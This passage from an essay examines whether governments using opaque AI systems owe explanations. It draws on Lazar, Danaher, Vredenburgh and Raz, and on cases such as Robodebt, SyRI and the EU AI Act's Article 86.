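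The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, gives an answer that does not depend on accuracy. His argument has four main steps:

1. People who govern with AI have power over others, who cannot affect them in the same way.
2. Except where the stakes are extraordinary, having good aims does not justify such power. People must also exercise it according to proper rules, and they must have the right to exercise it.
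3. These two conditions require publicity: members of the political community must be able to determine whether the powerful meet them.
4. Members of the community cannot determine this unless the powerful can explain how they make decisions.

Lazar calls the first condition in step 2 legitimacy and the second authority, though legitimacy in the usual sense includes parts of both. In his view, legitimacy requires rules that limit what the powerful may do, treat like cases alike, and let people challenge decisions and replace decision-makers. Authority comes from the community's authorization, typically through democratic processes.

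Step 3 is the least obvious, because one could accept that power needs limits and still think it enough for the powerful to respect them, whether or not anybody can check. Lazar replies that these limits are partly meant to make citizens and officials equals, and that people do not have an equal relationship if they cannot tell whether others are treating them as equals. He also compares authorization to consent, which is worth little if people do not know what they are consenting to and cannot tell when to withdraw it.

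In one of Lazar's examples, a town uses a computer system to appoint 1,000 litter constables. The system picks them at random, notifies them secretly and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter and cannot prove that he is a constable. Lazar argues that the town has failed to give the stranger authority over you.

This is a convincing case for making appointments public, but it does not show that the town must explain why the system picked *him*. It picked him at random, so there is no such reason. A public list of constables and an account of the lottery would solve the problem.

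Lazar would probably accept this, because he thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the community and only partly to the person affected. They need not explain each decision in advance, as long as they could explain it if asked. They can also meet the publicity requirement by explaining the whole decision system, including its rules, its training data, how it treats similar cases and who approved it.

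His example of Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much this can reveal. An automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits, based on their average income. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the system would spread her income over 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each, including those when she earned nothing. Once people knew about the averaging rule, they could see without examining individual files that it would go wrong for anyone with irregular work.

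Lazar also wants to know whether small changes in the data would reverse a decision, and whether the system responds to features that matter. One reason is that people have to assume a hidden process may be unreliable, though a well-tested track record can settle that worry. He also argues that officials act in the community's name and the community should be able to endorse or reject their reasons, which a track record does not make possible. He compares opaque government to a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. He argues that this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

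The comparison is a little unfair to an accurate system. A horoscope reader has no good reason to trust the astrologer, but a resident who does not understand a hurricane forecast can still have good reason to rely on it, because she can know that similar forecasts have usually been close.

Lazar takes a similar view of medicine, where most people would choose a more effective treatment over one that doctors can explain. He thinks opacity is tolerable there because researchers can test the treatment, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. Hurricane forecasting is similar in these respects. The benefits agency may have a tested system, but its interests differ from the claimant's because it saves money whenever it stops a payment, even by mistake.

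### Opaque evidence and opaque reasons

In a 2016 article on the "threat of algocracy", or rule by algorithm, the legal scholar John Danaher worried about opaque rule. He adapted the philosopher David Estlund's argument against giving experts more political power, which is that knowing best does not give someone the right to rule, because others can reasonably ask, "what makes you boss?" Danaher argued that reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy in a similar way, since citizens cannot follow the decision process or take a meaningful part in it. He considered limiting the use of algorithms and helping people keep up with them, but doubted that either would work without sacrificing other things we value.

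Greater accuracy does not remove this worry and may make it worse, because overruling a system becomes harder to justify as its performance improves. The worry also applies to a cabinet's AI adviser, which the European rights to explanation do not cover.

In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari use a theory of democracy on which officials and judges act legitimately only if their decisions serve the democratic lawmaker's aims, rest on reasons that fit those aims, and are accessible to the public. They argue that a machine-learning system may meet the first condition but fail the other two, because it produces its result by a statistical operation.

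Suppose a legislature ends benefits for anyone whose income exceeds a limit. A system predicts whether people are over the limit from their neighborhoods, ages and phone contracts, and is right 95 percent of the time. The results mostly serve the legislature's aim, but the legislature did not make a person's phone contract a reason to stop her benefits.

On this view, opacity matters less if the system supplies evidence for a reason that everyone can understand. An official who orders an evacuation can explain that there is a 10 percent chance of a surge and that evacuating is worthwhile above 5 percent, even though the model that produced the 10 percent is opaque. No such reason supports the benefits letter, because the law, like the bank's rule about jobs, depends on a fact and not on its probability.

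Beckman and his co-authors do not oppose every use of machine learning in government. They think it matters how far a system replaces decisions that people previously made for accessible reasons, and whether the institutions around it still provide such reasons. This seems sensible because a tool that sorts files for an official to read interferes less with giving reasons than one that writes the final letter.

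### Explanation as self-defense

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021) starts with the person subject to a decision rather than the public. She argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means representing their own interests and values to those who decide about them. Knowing the rules before a decision lets claimants plan, perhaps by reporting a new job on time, and an explanation afterward lets them find and challenge mistakes. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Dun & Bradstreet*, holding that people cannot properly contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it.

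One can also use Vredenburgh's argument to answer the objection about 300 extra mistakes. Suppose that, without explanations, only 10 percent of the people whom the opaque system wrongs succeed on appeal, so 450 of its 500 mistakes remain. If explanations allow 60 percent of the people whom the explainable system wrongs to succeed, only 320 of its 800 mistakes remain. The explainable system, though less accurate, leaves fewer mistakes as long as more than about 44 percent of the people it wrongs win their appeals.

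These numbers are invented, and real claimants may never appeal, especially if they are ill or have little money. An agency could measure how often this happens by auditing a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody challenged. If few people could use their explanations, the case for the less accurate system would be much weaker, unless the explanations had some other value.

### Authority without reasons

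The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave one of the best-known accounts of how accuracy can justify authority. According to the "normal justification thesis" in his book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), someone normally has authority over you if following their directives is likely to make you act better on the reasons you already have than judging for yourself would. He added that deciding correctly must matter more in that case than deciding for yourself. On this account, the authority need not explain each directive. Zagzebski's view that an expert's judgment should replace your own develops Raz's idea.

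An evacuation order fits Raz's account well. Residents have strong reasons to avoid drowning, and most will do better by following the order than by judging the danger themselves. A frail patient whose risk of death doubles if she leaves is an exception, and she can recognize this because she knows about her health. Raz could accept the exception, because he thought an authority might bind some people and not others on the same subject.

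His account fits the benefits letter less well, because the letter takes money from the claimant rather than helping her act on her own reasons. She may have a reason to support a welfare system that pays only eligible people, and an accurate algorithm may serve that reason. But that reason supports the agency's general policy and does not help her if the algorithm is wrong about her.

Even Raz thought that people must be able to know whether an authority is accurate. In a 2006 essay, he argued that an authority's legitimacy must be "knowable to its subjects", because people who cannot tell which authorities to trust will follow good ones only by luck. This is also a kind of publicity requirement, but a published and independently checked record could often satisfy it.

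Another objection to Lazar is that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it violates some other right. A secret scoring rule may prevent a claimant from defending herself, hide discrimination, or keep voters from judging their government. If it does none of these, it is hard to say whom the secrecy has wronged. This argument explains why few people mind opaque weather models. It also fits the European rules, which require explanations for people who may need to contest a decision.

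Lazar would reply by describing a hypothetical state that respects every right but makes it impossible for citizens to find out that it does. Many people would think something is wrong with such a state. A defender of the rights-based argument could say that citizens have a right to be *able* to check, but that comes close to accepting Lazar's third step. The two sides may therefore disagree less about whether publicity is needed than about how much detail it requires.

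Others, including John Zerilli and colleagues in a 2019 article on transparency, object that defenders of explanation hold machines to a higher standard than people. Evidence that officials rationalize their decisions gives this objection some force. Lazar answers that an institution can explain a decision without knowing what its officials were thinking, by showing which procedure and evidence they used, what rationale they gave and who authorized them. He thinks institutions can meet the same demands when they use algorithms.

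French law mostly avoids holding algorithms to a stricter standard than officials. Since 1979, French authorities have had to state the legal and factual grounds for many kinds of unfavorable individual decisions, whether or not an algorithm helped make them. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is more open to the charge of a double standard, because it gives a claimant no right to an explanation if an official reached the same decision without AI. She then has to rely on her country's ordinary administrative law.

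### Explaining reliance instead of the output

A government that cannot explain an algorithm's output can still explain why it relies on the algorithm. It could publish who approved the system, what it was tested on, how often it wrongly flags people, where it performs badly and what officials do when it may be wrong. This would satisfy Raz's demand that people be able to know whom to trust, and much of what Lazar demands.

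Such an explanation seems sufficient for hurricane warnings, provided it also covers whether the current storm is unlike those in the training data, because a resident does not have to show that the forecast is wrong about her in particular.

An explanation of reliance is not enough for the benefits claimant, who would still have no stated reason to dispute. It would not satisfy EU law either if the officer relied strongly on the recommendation, because *Dun & Bradstreet* requires an account of how the system used the claimant's own data. Article 86 is closer to a compromise. It requires an explanation of the AI system's role, which resembles an explanation of reliance. It also requires an explanation of the main elements of the *decision*, which need not be the reasons for the model's output.

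An agency can use this difference to keep an opaque system. The system can choose which files officers open, but the agency would stop a payment only if the file shows the claimant is ineligible. The letter would then cite a wage payment in March, which she can dispute. The agency would need to explain to the public only why it trusts the system to choose files.

Choosing whom to investigate can still be unfair. Suppose two groups each include 10,000 eligible claimants, and the system flags 1 percent of these claimants in the first group and 4 percent in the second. Officers will needlessly investigate 100 people in the first group and 400 in the second, even if they correct every mistake before stopping a payment. The agency should therefore publish the false positive rate for each group.

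The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from several agencies and pick out people for fraud investigations, and it kept the risk model secret. In 2020, the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, even though a flag did not by itself take away anyone's benefits. It ruled this way partly because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked or whether it discriminated.

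If a cabinet used an AI adviser, explaining why it relied on the adviser would be useful but not enough. A minister could cite the adviser's record to support its forecast for the drinks tax, but she would have to explain herself why the benefits are worth the cost. Because the European rights to explanation cover only individual decisions, legislators, journalists and voters would have to ask her for that explanation.
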